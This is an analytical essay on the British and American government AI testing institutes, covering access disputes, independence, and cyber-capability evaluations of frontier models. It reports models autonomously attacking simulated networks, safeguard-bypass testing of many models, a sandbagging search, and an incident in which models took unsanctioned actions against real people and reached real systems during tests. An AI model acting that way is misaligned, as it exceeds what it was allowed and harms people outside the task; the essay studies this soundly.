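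The Gemini case also contradicts the Financial Times's report that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model withheld from the British institute before launch. More than a year earlier, by Google's own account, the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro late. The newspaper may have meant that Mythos 5.1 was the first model deliberately withheld.

### The American government's say in British access

Anthropic has not explained why it withheld Mythos 5.1. It announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security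 Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

Two days before the Politico story, the companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior American official quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) gave the reason that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Yet the British government told ITPro that UK AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Both statements can be true if American testers had already finished with Astra.

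The White House then dropped the request, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without displeasing the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). They still had no obligation to do so.

It was the second such interruption in four months. The first came on 12 June, when Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes. British testers therefore need the company's consent and, at least for the strongest American models, the US government's tolerance. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute went further and called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

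Newton-Rex proposed making independent testing compulsory. Parliament could probably make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that would not have given a British tester any power over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations.

### Who can hold back a finding?

UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, described itself in its published approach to evaluations as "an independent evaluator" that would release a selection of its results. It would restrict proprietary, sensitive and national-security information, and keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. Much of the proprietary information must belong to the companies, so they have grounds to object to some passages in the reports. It is not publicly clear whether a company can also delay a British report, or remove a sentence just because it is embarrassing.

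The American terms are at least as obscure. In 2024 US AISI showed Anthropic and OpenAI its initial findings before publishing anything. There is no sign that either company used the preview to change the reports, and the Claude report was unflattering. NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements does not mention any right for a company to see, delay or redact a report.

Outsiders often can't find out which models the testers received. In January 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI the same early access as Google had for Gemini 3. He declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But when journalists asked about Mythos 5.1 in September, the Cabinet Office volunteered that the institute had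 tested GPT-6 Astra, so the government seems more willing to disclose access when the news is good.

If ministers won't name a company that refuses, the refusal won't hurt its public reputation unless a journalist finds out.

UK AISI has also published harsh results without naming the companies. Raconteur contrasted the institute's two detailed evaluations with its results on 22 anonymous models. Those models faced 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards or make them perform illicit tasks. Every model was vulnerable, and the attempts exposed more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. The results are strong evidence of an industry-wide problem, but a customer couldn't use them to avoid the worst model. The institute's 2026 hacking reports name models, so anonymity is no longer its usual practice in that field.

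### Money and staff

Taxpayers fund both institutes. The American centre has about $10 million a year. The Associated Press reported that UK AISI has roughly eight times as much, which would be around $80 million, and Bloomberg has called it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Neither institute depends on fees from the companies it tests, so the simplest kind of capture, in which an auditor fears losing a paying client, doesn't apply.

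A tester short of resources can still depend on the companies it tests. The American centre has about 30 people, so it probably has to rely more on what a developer's engineers tell it about a model and is less able to repeat their work. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out that UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. On that view, the White House was giving priority to the tester with less capacity.

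Companies help pay for some of the research that UK AISI funds. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the backers of the alignment fund it opened in summer 2025. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would add about £5.6 million, more than a third of the fund's original £15 million. The money goes to outside researchers, so it doesn't pay for tests of OpenAI's models. But if UK AISI hopes its donors will give again, it has another reason to stay on good terms with them.

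Staff have moved in both directions between the institutes and the companies. UK AISI recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Elizabeth Kelly, US AISI's first director, joined Anthropic soon after leaving the institute in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute, has advised Anthropic and Microsoft since October 2025. He still defends the original argument for the institute, at least in public, as he did in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

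A tester who hopes for a job at Anthropic might go easy on its models, or she might try to impress the company by finding a flaw its own staff had missed, since it would be hiring her to find flaws. The effect on what she publishes is harder to guess, because an employer may admire a discovery and still prefer to keep it private. Nobody has publicly identified a finding that changed because a tester wanted a job.

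### Partnerships with the companies

The British government has other business with the developers its institute tests. On the day it renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced a partnership with Anthropic, run by its new Sovereign AI unit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he hoped Claude would help agencies improve public services and promised to keep working with UK AISI on evaluations, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. The government planned more such agreements with leading AI companies.

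The British government signed an agreement with OpenAI that July, which covered the use of AI in public services and investment in infrastructure. A partnership with Google DeepMind followed in December and gave British scientists priority access to some of the company's research tools. Both agreements also included commitments to further work with UK AISI.

Until UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, the same department housed the testers and pursued these deals. A minister who has told voters that a company's model will improve their public services would not welcome a report that its safeguards don't work. This is a conflict of interest, even if no minister acts on it. The deals also give the government some leverage, because a large customer can ask for a thorough test before it buys. A government that plans to use a model in its own offices also has a reason to want the flaws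 found, though perhaps not published.

The UK government treats independence and partnership as compatible. In a factsheet on UK AISI's trends report, it lists "independent testing" and then "close collaboration with developers" among its main actions. Financial auditors also have to work with their clients, but the law usually requires a large company to have an auditor, so a company that disliked its last audit can't avoid the next one.

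### Ministers and the law

UK AISI is part of the civil service and has no statutory powers, as *UK AI Safety Institute Has No Enforcement Powers* noted in March 2026. Its web page for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) calls the institute "a research organisation within" DSIT, although responsibility for it had moved to the Cabinet Office three months earlier.

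Ministers can therefore direct the institute closely, and they have. Kyle took bias out of its scope and told it which kinds of model to test. According to Jackson, in 2024 he also dismissed Nitarshan Rajkumar, a senior policy adviser who had co-founded the institute, and the government scrapped a planned office in San Francisco. The institute's claim to be independent is best understood as meaning independent of the companies, not of ministers.

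In November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the government would legislate to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. That would have addressed both kinds of dependence. Without such a law, no statute stops a minister from withholding a report to please a company, though there is no public evidence that a minister has done so.

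### Would a voluntary tester soften its findings?

The institutes may have a reason to soften their findings if they can't do their job without new models, companies decide whether to supply them, and a damaging report makes a company less willing to supply the next one. A tester who wants future access might then choose gentler words, or tell the company privately and publish nothing. Even a sincere tester might decide that ten discreet evaluations protect more people than one damaging public report followed by exclusion.

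Joyce Hakmeh, a security analyst, told PoliticsHome in 2026 that governments were relying on the goodwill of AI firms and that expecting developers to police their own products "can only go so far".

Whether the argument works depends mostly on how much a tester loses by publishing an embarrassing report, and the record suggests that it has usually lost little. Anthropic kept cooperating after the 2024 report that public jailbreaks got past Claude's safeguards. It worked with both institutes on its security in 2025 and gave UK AISI the Mythos Preview in April 2026. Companies also benefit from the testing, because they can learn of serious flaws before criminals exploit them. CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and showed that an attacker who combined them with hijacking could succeed about half the time. According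 to Burges Salmon, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

The best evidence against the institutes softening their findings is the incident report UK AISI published in the autumn of 2026. During its hacking tests that July, models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people outside the tests, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for the most serious case. After the report, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) mentioned the two events together but noted that Anthropic had not linked them. The White House's request is a more likely explanation for Anthropic's decision.

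UK AISI does not seem to have become quieter after September, as it should have if fear of exclusion governed what it published. On 23 October it released a second, longer investigation, which is summarised in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues found that the troubling behaviour was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, although other companies' models showed it too. They named the model even though, as far as anyone outside knew, they still had no access to the company's next one.

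This evidence is limited, because the incident happened in the institute's own tests and involved outsiders, so hiding it would have been difficult, and disastrous if discovered. Anthropic had also done its own analysis. Readers can't tell from a published criticism how many others the institute withheld. UK AISI sometimes embarrasses a developer, so it doesn't withhold all criticism, but it could still be gentler than a tester with guaranteed access.

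A better check is whether a tester treats companies whose permission it needs differently from the others. The American centre does badly on this check. It published detailed criticism of the safeguards on Chinese models that anyone can download, and nothing similar about a named American model after 2024. Softening its criticism of American companies would produce that pattern, but so would following the White House's instructions, and the public record doesn't show which explanation is right. UK AISI does better, because its 2026 reports on hacking ability cover closed American models as well as open Chinese ones.

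### Tests as publicity

A company gains most if the tester reports flaws privately and the company can tell the public that a government examined its model. Something close to this happened in September 2025. CAISI had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems, and NIST announced the work but sent readers to the two companies' blogs for the improvements. The AI Security Institute did the same, and said it was pleased that the companies had shared their insights. The companies did disclose real weaknesses, and security researchers normally wait for a repair before publishing. But the arrangement let the companies describe their own flaws to the public in terms of how they were fixing them.

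Companies used the testing in their publicity from the start. When US AISI announced its first agreements in August 2024, Jack Clark of Anthropic said the collaboration would "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment". The institute had not yet published any results on Anthropic's models. OpenAI's system card for o1 later mentioned the government tests but not their results.

The timing in 2024 also suited the companies politically. California's legislature was passing SB 1047, which would have put legal duties on developers of the largest models, with penalties for breaking them. OpenAI, Google and Meta had written to lawmakers with concerns about it. On the day of the federal announcement, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that it was important for such testing to happen "at the national level", which Jackson took as a dig at the bill.

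Voluntary federal testing gave OpenAI an alternative to cite when arguing against a binding state law. The tester didn't have to soften its findings to be useful in this way, and the more rigorous and respected the tests are, the more they strengthen the argument. This supports the present-harms critics more strongly than anything in the test reports.

### The terms for private evaluators

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published terms for some private evaluators that are clearer than any made public for either government's testers. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its employees, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

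*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) sets out OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Readers of a METR report on OpenAI therefore know roughly what the company could have removed, while readers of a report from either government's testers have to guess.

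The private evaluators depend on the companies in a different way, since Anthropic and OpenAI picked them. A few weeks earlier, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) had objected to this practice, arguing that safety claims about AI rested entirely on companies' own evaluations or on testers the companies had selected. That claim overlooks the two state evaluators, although they too mostly test what the companies choose to hand over.

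The memo proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, so that no developer could pick a lenient one. Industry fees would fund it. Participation would be voluntary, however, so a developer that disliked its auditor could presumably withdraw.

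## Has a government test ever moved the argument about AI risk?

No prominent optimist or pessimist appears to have changed their forecast of catastrophe because of a government test. But UK AISI's 2026 reports on hacking made it harder to dismiss the companies' warnings as advertising, and Britain's cybersecurity officials used the reports to press for faster action.

Those reports are the best place to look for a test that changed someone's mind, because they name the models, and readers with very different views of Anthropic and OpenAI saw the same numbers.

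### The April test of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and suggested that it was too dangerous to release to the public. Commentators argued over whether this was a warning or an advertisement. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments wanted independent verification either way. UK AISI had early access to the model and had run the same kinds of hacking test since 2023, so it could compare Mythos fairly with older models.

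UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* includes tests in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded at them 73% of the time.

The second was an attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

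Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but they give only a rough idea of how often it succeeds. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

The institute concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks without help, once someone had given it access and told it to attack. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the simulated network had no security staff and little defensive software. The test also did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms.

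In other ways, the test might have understated the danger. Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who could pay for more might have got further. Mythos failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part, so the test showed little about its ability to attack machinery.

### What readers took from it

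Journalists who suspected hype pointed to the lack of defenders in the institute's test. Tom Quinn wrote on the technology site Digit that it was still unclear whether the "much-hyped" Mythos was the fundamental threat Anthropic described, because the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. He reported that caveat correctly. His article also described Mythos as powerful on isolated tasks but weaker on long attacks, which matches its scores, although no earlier model had finished the long attack.

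UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* also found the results "more nuanced" than the hype. It cited, among other evidence, that Mythos completed more than 85% of apprentice-level tasks, a new high. But those tasks are weak evidence about whether there was a leap in ability, because a model that already solves most of them has little room to improve. The expert tasks and the simulated network were better evidence.

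The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* instead opened with the completed attack, then reported the same limits Quinn had relied on.

Security specialists used the test too, including one who distrusted Anthropic's publicity for its model. In *Mythos or mirage*, a post for the consultancy Airbus Protect, Jowers (2026) complained of the "usual industry fanfare" around Mythos and urged the people who design companies' defences to look past the marketing to the problems of running such a model. He treated the institute's evaluation of Mythos as their first glimpse of what they faced.

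None of these writers is a leading optimist or pessimist, so we can't infer from them how either camp as a whole reacted. But they show that someone inclined to doubt the company and someone inclined to worry could both use the report without disputing its numbers.

The test supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos was much better at hacking than earlier models. It could not settle whether Anthropic was right to withhold the model, because that depended partly on how well it would perform against real defenders.

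### A second company's model

Soon after testing Anthropic's model, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model to finish The Last Ones. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

The two models performed about equally. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks and Mythos 68.6%, according to gentic.news, which also reported that GPT-5.5 completed the network attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos in three. The institute had given Mythos 73% in April, so it had presumably changed the tasks it selected or how it ran them. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports three completed attacks for GPT-5.5 rather than two, but neither difference matters much with samples this small.

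This result made it harder to argue that Anthropic had invented the danger to sell its product, since a rival's model could now do nearly the same things. It also gave sceptics a better argument than the one about hype, which was that Anthropic could no longer present Mythos's hacking ability as unique. A pessimist could reply that withholding one dangerous model delays the danger only briefly when a competitor is weeks behind.

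On 13 May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The earlier version had finished The Last Ones in three of ten, but the rise to six is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time (p = 0.37 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). The Cooling Tower result is more convincing because no model had finished that attack before.

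Shah still wrote that Anthropic "claims" the model is too powerful for general release. The British tests had largely confirmed the model's ability by then, but a reporter could reasonably attribute the judgment about releasing it to the company.

### A network without a planted weakness

In April, UK AISI promised harder tests with stronger defences. It published the most difficult so far on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises organisations on cyber defence, reviewed the design.

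The institute had deliberately left a way into its earlier networks. This time it did not, so the models had to find one the designers had missed.

| | The Last Ones, April | Zero Energy, December |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weakness | Yes | No |
| Defences | Weak | Automated controls and many standard precautions |
| Security team responding | No | No |
| Starting point | Access to the network | More internal access than intended, but no login details |
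| Best model's completed attacks | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although the institute thought the model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Twelve successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least about 74% under the same conditions, so this result is much firmer than the one from April.

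Those conditions favoured the models. The institute tested them without the safeguards OpenAI uses in public versions. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped notice or kept their access. A setup error also gave them more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models in effect began as attackers who already had a foothold.

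The setup error matters to the argument because The Last Ones also started from inside, so neither test shows how well these models can get into a protected company from outside. The institute plans to measure the two stages separately in its next version of Zero Energy.

The simulated network was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. An attacker has fewer openings in a small network but also less to search through, so it is hard to say whether this made the test easier or harder. The models had no internet access. The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and thought the models could probably do more.

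Many headlines used the fastest of 12 runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Thesis9 also corrected reports that the model had done in five hours what took people five months. The institute had spent those five months building the network, and nobody has published how long human attackers would need to break into it.

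### The first reactions in December

The clearest admission of surprise came from the testers. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." According to Thesis9, the institute has repeatedly raised its forecasts of hacking ability this year. This is the closest thing to a documented change of mind about any of these reports, but the people who changed their minds already took the danger seriously.

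OpenAI did not dispute the result. Two weeks earlier it had given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical". A model meets OpenAI's definition of that level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. UK AISI thought its results supported the rating, and Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second criterion. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed, one level lower.

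OpenAI's main reply, given to the Guardian, was that the institute had tested a pre-release version, and that the company had then launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone wanting more help with hacking. So by December the company and the testers agreed on what the model could do with its safeguards off, but they had no comparable public test of how hard it would be to do the same thing with them on.

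The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published the same day as the test, told organisations that the progress of frontier models had changed the risk they faced. According to its more careful passages, quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards, though defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks. The result was not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

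The NCSC asked organisations to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within hours rather than days, and warned that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It acknowledged that most of its advice was not new. The NCSC belongs to the national-security camp, helped with the test and had been warning about AI for months, so its response does not show that the result persuaded a doubter. But the response shows that officials can act on a test without agreeing about catastrophe, because patching servers makes sense whether or not AI could cause one.

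The NCSC went beyond its evidence when it expected freely downloadable models to reach a similar level during 2027. It relied on the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that these models lag the best closed models by a few months, but the institute had warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The forecast is still an extrapolation, though less rash than it might seem, because it allows a year, which is longer than the estimated lag.

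Only four days passed between the report and 5 December, and most early reactions came from security officials, the company and the specialist press. Prominent optimists and pessimists may still respond.

### What a private tester found

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a cautious reader some reason for doubt. The security company found that the model could consistently identify and exploit serious flaws, and that its misuse could pose a real risk. But the abilities Irregular observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". UK AISI, by contrast, saw the same model take over a hardened network in every completed run.

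The two testers may have meant different things by "hardened". Zero Energy followed many good practices, but it had no security team, and the setup error let the models start inside the network. It would be reasonable both to call the network hardened and to say it wasn't fully hardened. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" allows the same disagreement because it depends on what counts as a hardened target.

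Irregular also tested how well the models avoid detection, a question the British institute had left open. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, so the newer model was apparently better at breaking in but hardly any better at avoiding detection. That fits the NCSC's view that companies would probably notice such an attack, though a company with no one on duty at night might notice too late.

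Astra scored 100% and Sol 94% on Irregular's own simulated network attacks. On Zero Energy, one model succeeded every time and the other never did. Easier tests had almost stopped distinguishing between them, so the institute has good reason to keep building harder ones, even if each stays useful for only a few months.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was meant to give people who disagree about AI risk a common set of facts. It combines results from more than 30 models that the institute tested over two years, all released by October 2025. UK AISI does not name the models in its charts, so readers can use the report to argue about how fast AI is advancing, but not about whether a particular company exaggerates.

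Its best-known finding is that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete doubled about every eight months. The institute measured a task's length by how long it would take a human expert, and then found the length at which models succeed half the time. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The institute described eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so the real pace could be faster.

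The Mythos test suggests that someone who had relied on the eight-month doubling time would probably have been too relaxed. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubled every eight months, they would need almost three years to get from one-hour tasks to a 20-hour task like The Last Ones, reaching it in roughly the spring of 2028. Mythos finished that attack in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and its newer version did so in six of ten a month later. This is a loose comparison, because The Last Ones is a single task and the institute allowed Mythos 40 times as many tokens as it allows on apprentice-level challenges.

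Other findings in the report would appeal to different readers:

- On 11 tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best score rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The tasks were simplified, and models did worst at the later stages. The institute thought them unlikely to succeed in the real world.
- The institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models reasoning about deliberately doing badly, and found none. It could not rule out that they had hidden it.
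- It found ways past the safeguards of every model it tested. For two models released six months apart, the effort an expert needed to get help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours.
- People who used a chatbot to research political issues ended up believing no more misinformation than people who searched the internet themselves.
- A third of the people in a British survey had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year.

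People who disagree about AI risk could each quote part of the report accurately and leave out the rest. A pessimist would start with the findings on self-replication, an optimist would start with misinformation or the improving safeguards, and a critic focused on present harms would start with emotional dependence.

Readers can easily take even a single figure to mean more than it does. In one study, people without scientific training who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a laboratory procedure with viruses, compared with people who used only the internet. Odds are successes divided by failures, so the success rate with AI was less than 4.7 times as high. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 34% with AI. If 40% had succeeded, it would mean 76%. The study measured the plans people wrote, and a beginner with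 a workable plan might not be able to carry it out.

The British government made the clearest use of the report, citing it in a factsheet as support for more testing. No well-known critic of either camp appears to have said that its figures changed their view. The institute warned that the report "should not be read as a forecast", though much of the argument about AI risk is about forecasts.

### From simulated networks to real attacks

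Once the institutes had shown that models could attack a network, the dispute turned to how much real attackers would gain, and evidence on that came more slowly. In September 2026, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software companies were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Optimists could reasonably have taken this as a sign that AI was helping defenders more than criminals.

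Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued that same week that the advantage would not last, because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, went further and warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had still not seen the exploitation of flaws rise as much as their discovery.

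Three weeks later the NCSC reported an increase since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. This seems to conflict with the statement of 3 November. The NCSC may have received most of the reports after that statement, or it may have been counting different things, since an attack can use AI without adding to the total number of attacks.

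The attackers were not using anything like the abilities that UK AISI had tested. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and they often used cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. These tools let them work faster, more cheaply and at greater scale, but gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked.

The NCSC's evidence is compatible with both optimism and pessimism about AI risk. Optimists can say that good basic security would have stopped most of these attacks, as it would have before AI, while pessimists can say that if cheap models already cause a marked rise, much better ones will cause a larger rise when they become cheap too. The evidence is probably a better guide to next year's hacking than any test on a simulated network, but it has little bearing on the risk of human extinction.

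### Why a forecast can survive the evidence

A forecast of catastrophe depends on several steps, and a capability test provides evidence about only the first. A test result can therefore have little effect on the forecast, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two people divide the path to catastrophe into three steps: a model becomes able to mount a serious attack, someone or the model itself carries one out and nobody stops it, and the damage grows beyond recovery.

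| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Models have the ability | 90% | 90% |
| An attack happens and nobody stops it | 60% | 10% |
| The damage is beyond recovery | 50% | 10% |
| Forecast before the test | 27% | 0.9% |
| Forecast after the test proves the ability | 30% | 1% |

Each row gives the chance of a step if the earlier ones have happened, so multiplying the three gives the forecast. The test raises the 90% to 100% for both people. They now agree completely about the ability, but the pessimist's forecast is still 30 times the optimist's.

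If the optimist had initially given the ability only a 20% chance, the test would have raised his forecast of catastrophe fivefold, from 0.2% to 1%. He would have changed his mind considerably about AI, but could still honestly tell an interviewer that catastrophe was very unlikely. A public change of position is therefore a poor measure of whether people learned anything from a test.

Mistrust isn't needed to explain this. Unlike the suspicious readers in the earlier example, both people in the table believe the institute entirely.

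The hacking tests also leave out what many pessimists fear most, a model that attacks without being asked. UK AISI explicitly told Mythos to attack. That summer's incidents, in which models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, were more relevant to this fear. Martin reported that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. The pessimists' case from these incidents rests on what the models chose to do, which the institute's scores for hacking ability don't measure.

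Better tests could still narrow the gap on the second step. If a model kept beating a network with alert security staff, starting from outside and with its public safeguards on, the optimist would find it hard to defend his 10%. If it kept failing, the pessimist's 60% would look too high. The two people in the example also differ by a factor of five on the third step, but no institute can run a comparable test of it because it concerns how a whole society would recover from an attack.

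## Who says they trust the institutes?

On 21 October 2024, 66 organisations asked the leaders of Congress to give US AISI a basis in law. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Lockheed Martin, the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. It was probably the widest show of support either institute has had. But the signers asked only for that legal basis, and someone can want a tester to exist without caring whether it publishes its reports or expecting to believe them if it does.

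### The 2024 letter to Congress

ITI and ARI (2024) organised the letter. ITI is the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, and ARI is the nonprofit that later accepted Lutnick's renaming of the American institute with relief. About two-thirds of the signers were businesses or business associations.

| Kind of signer | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 38 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Palantir |
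| Trade associations | 7 | ITI, TechNet, National Retail Federation |
| Nonprofits, think tanks and universities | 21 | Center for AI Policy, Public Knowledge, Carnegie Mellon |

About half a dozen signers were pessimist groups, including the Center for AI Policy and a research centre at Berkeley that works on keeping AI under human control. The optimists included Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, and the Center for Data Innovation, which four months later called the British renaming a missed chance. Defence companies also signed, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and a General Dynamics subsidiary.

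Few critics who focus on AI's present harms signed. Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group, and Thorn, which fights child sexual abuse, might count as such critics, but AI Now and Gebru's institute are not on the list. Andreessen's venture capital firm is not on it either. Their absence is weak evidence of distrust, because the organisers may never have asked them.

The signers wanted an institute with enough money for research and pre-deployment testing. They argued that a law would give NIST's role some certainty, and that without one, other countries might write the rules for AI. They did not ask for any power over companies or any duty to publish results. The institute's first report on a model came four weeks later, so the signers could not have been vouching for its published test results.

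The organisers also had different reasons for wanting the same law. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, the group's president, Brad Carson, presented voluntary standards and testing as the foundation of AI safety, while Jason Oxman, who runs ITI, emphasised innovation and adoption.

The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* warned that, without a law, the Commerce Department could change the institute's scope or abolish it on its own authority. The Center also feared that America would fall behind better-funded institutes such as UK AISI. Congress passed neither of the two bills that the signers favoured, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick changed the institute's scope without needing Congress's consent.

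### Asking for the reports

The pause on CAISI's public reports in June 2026 gave people a reason to say whether they wanted to read them. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, responded by writing that NIST's experts had become "a trusted resource, for America's top AI innovators" (Budd, 2026). Budd was describing the companies' trust in their tester, although "a trusted resource" sounds like a general endorsement when quoted alone. A critic concerned with AI's present harms might well see the companies' trust as a reason for suspicion.

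Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". The officials who had ordered the pause could have agreed to this and still released nothing, by saying that no publication was possible. His office's press release four days later left the qualification out of its headline, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

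He treated the security flaws that CAISI had found in DeepSeek's models as established, and thought the reports helped American businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". But both CAISI reports he cited were about DeepSeek, and he did not mention the unflattering 2024 report on Claude, so his letter doesn't show whether he would be as keen to publish bad news about an American company. He mainly argued that open findings help American researchers and firms compete.

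Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry's claims and wants more regulation. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, published in September, Marcus (2026) complained that almost nobody knew what was in the US government's new framework for testing frontier models. The Protect Democracy Project had shared with him 132 pages it obtained through a lawsuit, but he thought they revealed very little.

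Marcus described the framework as a way to decide which models companies could release. It is officially voluntary, although the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic that June shows why someone might doubt that. He was asking to see the rules of the tests, which someone who distrusts the testers has at least as much reason to request as someone who trusts them.

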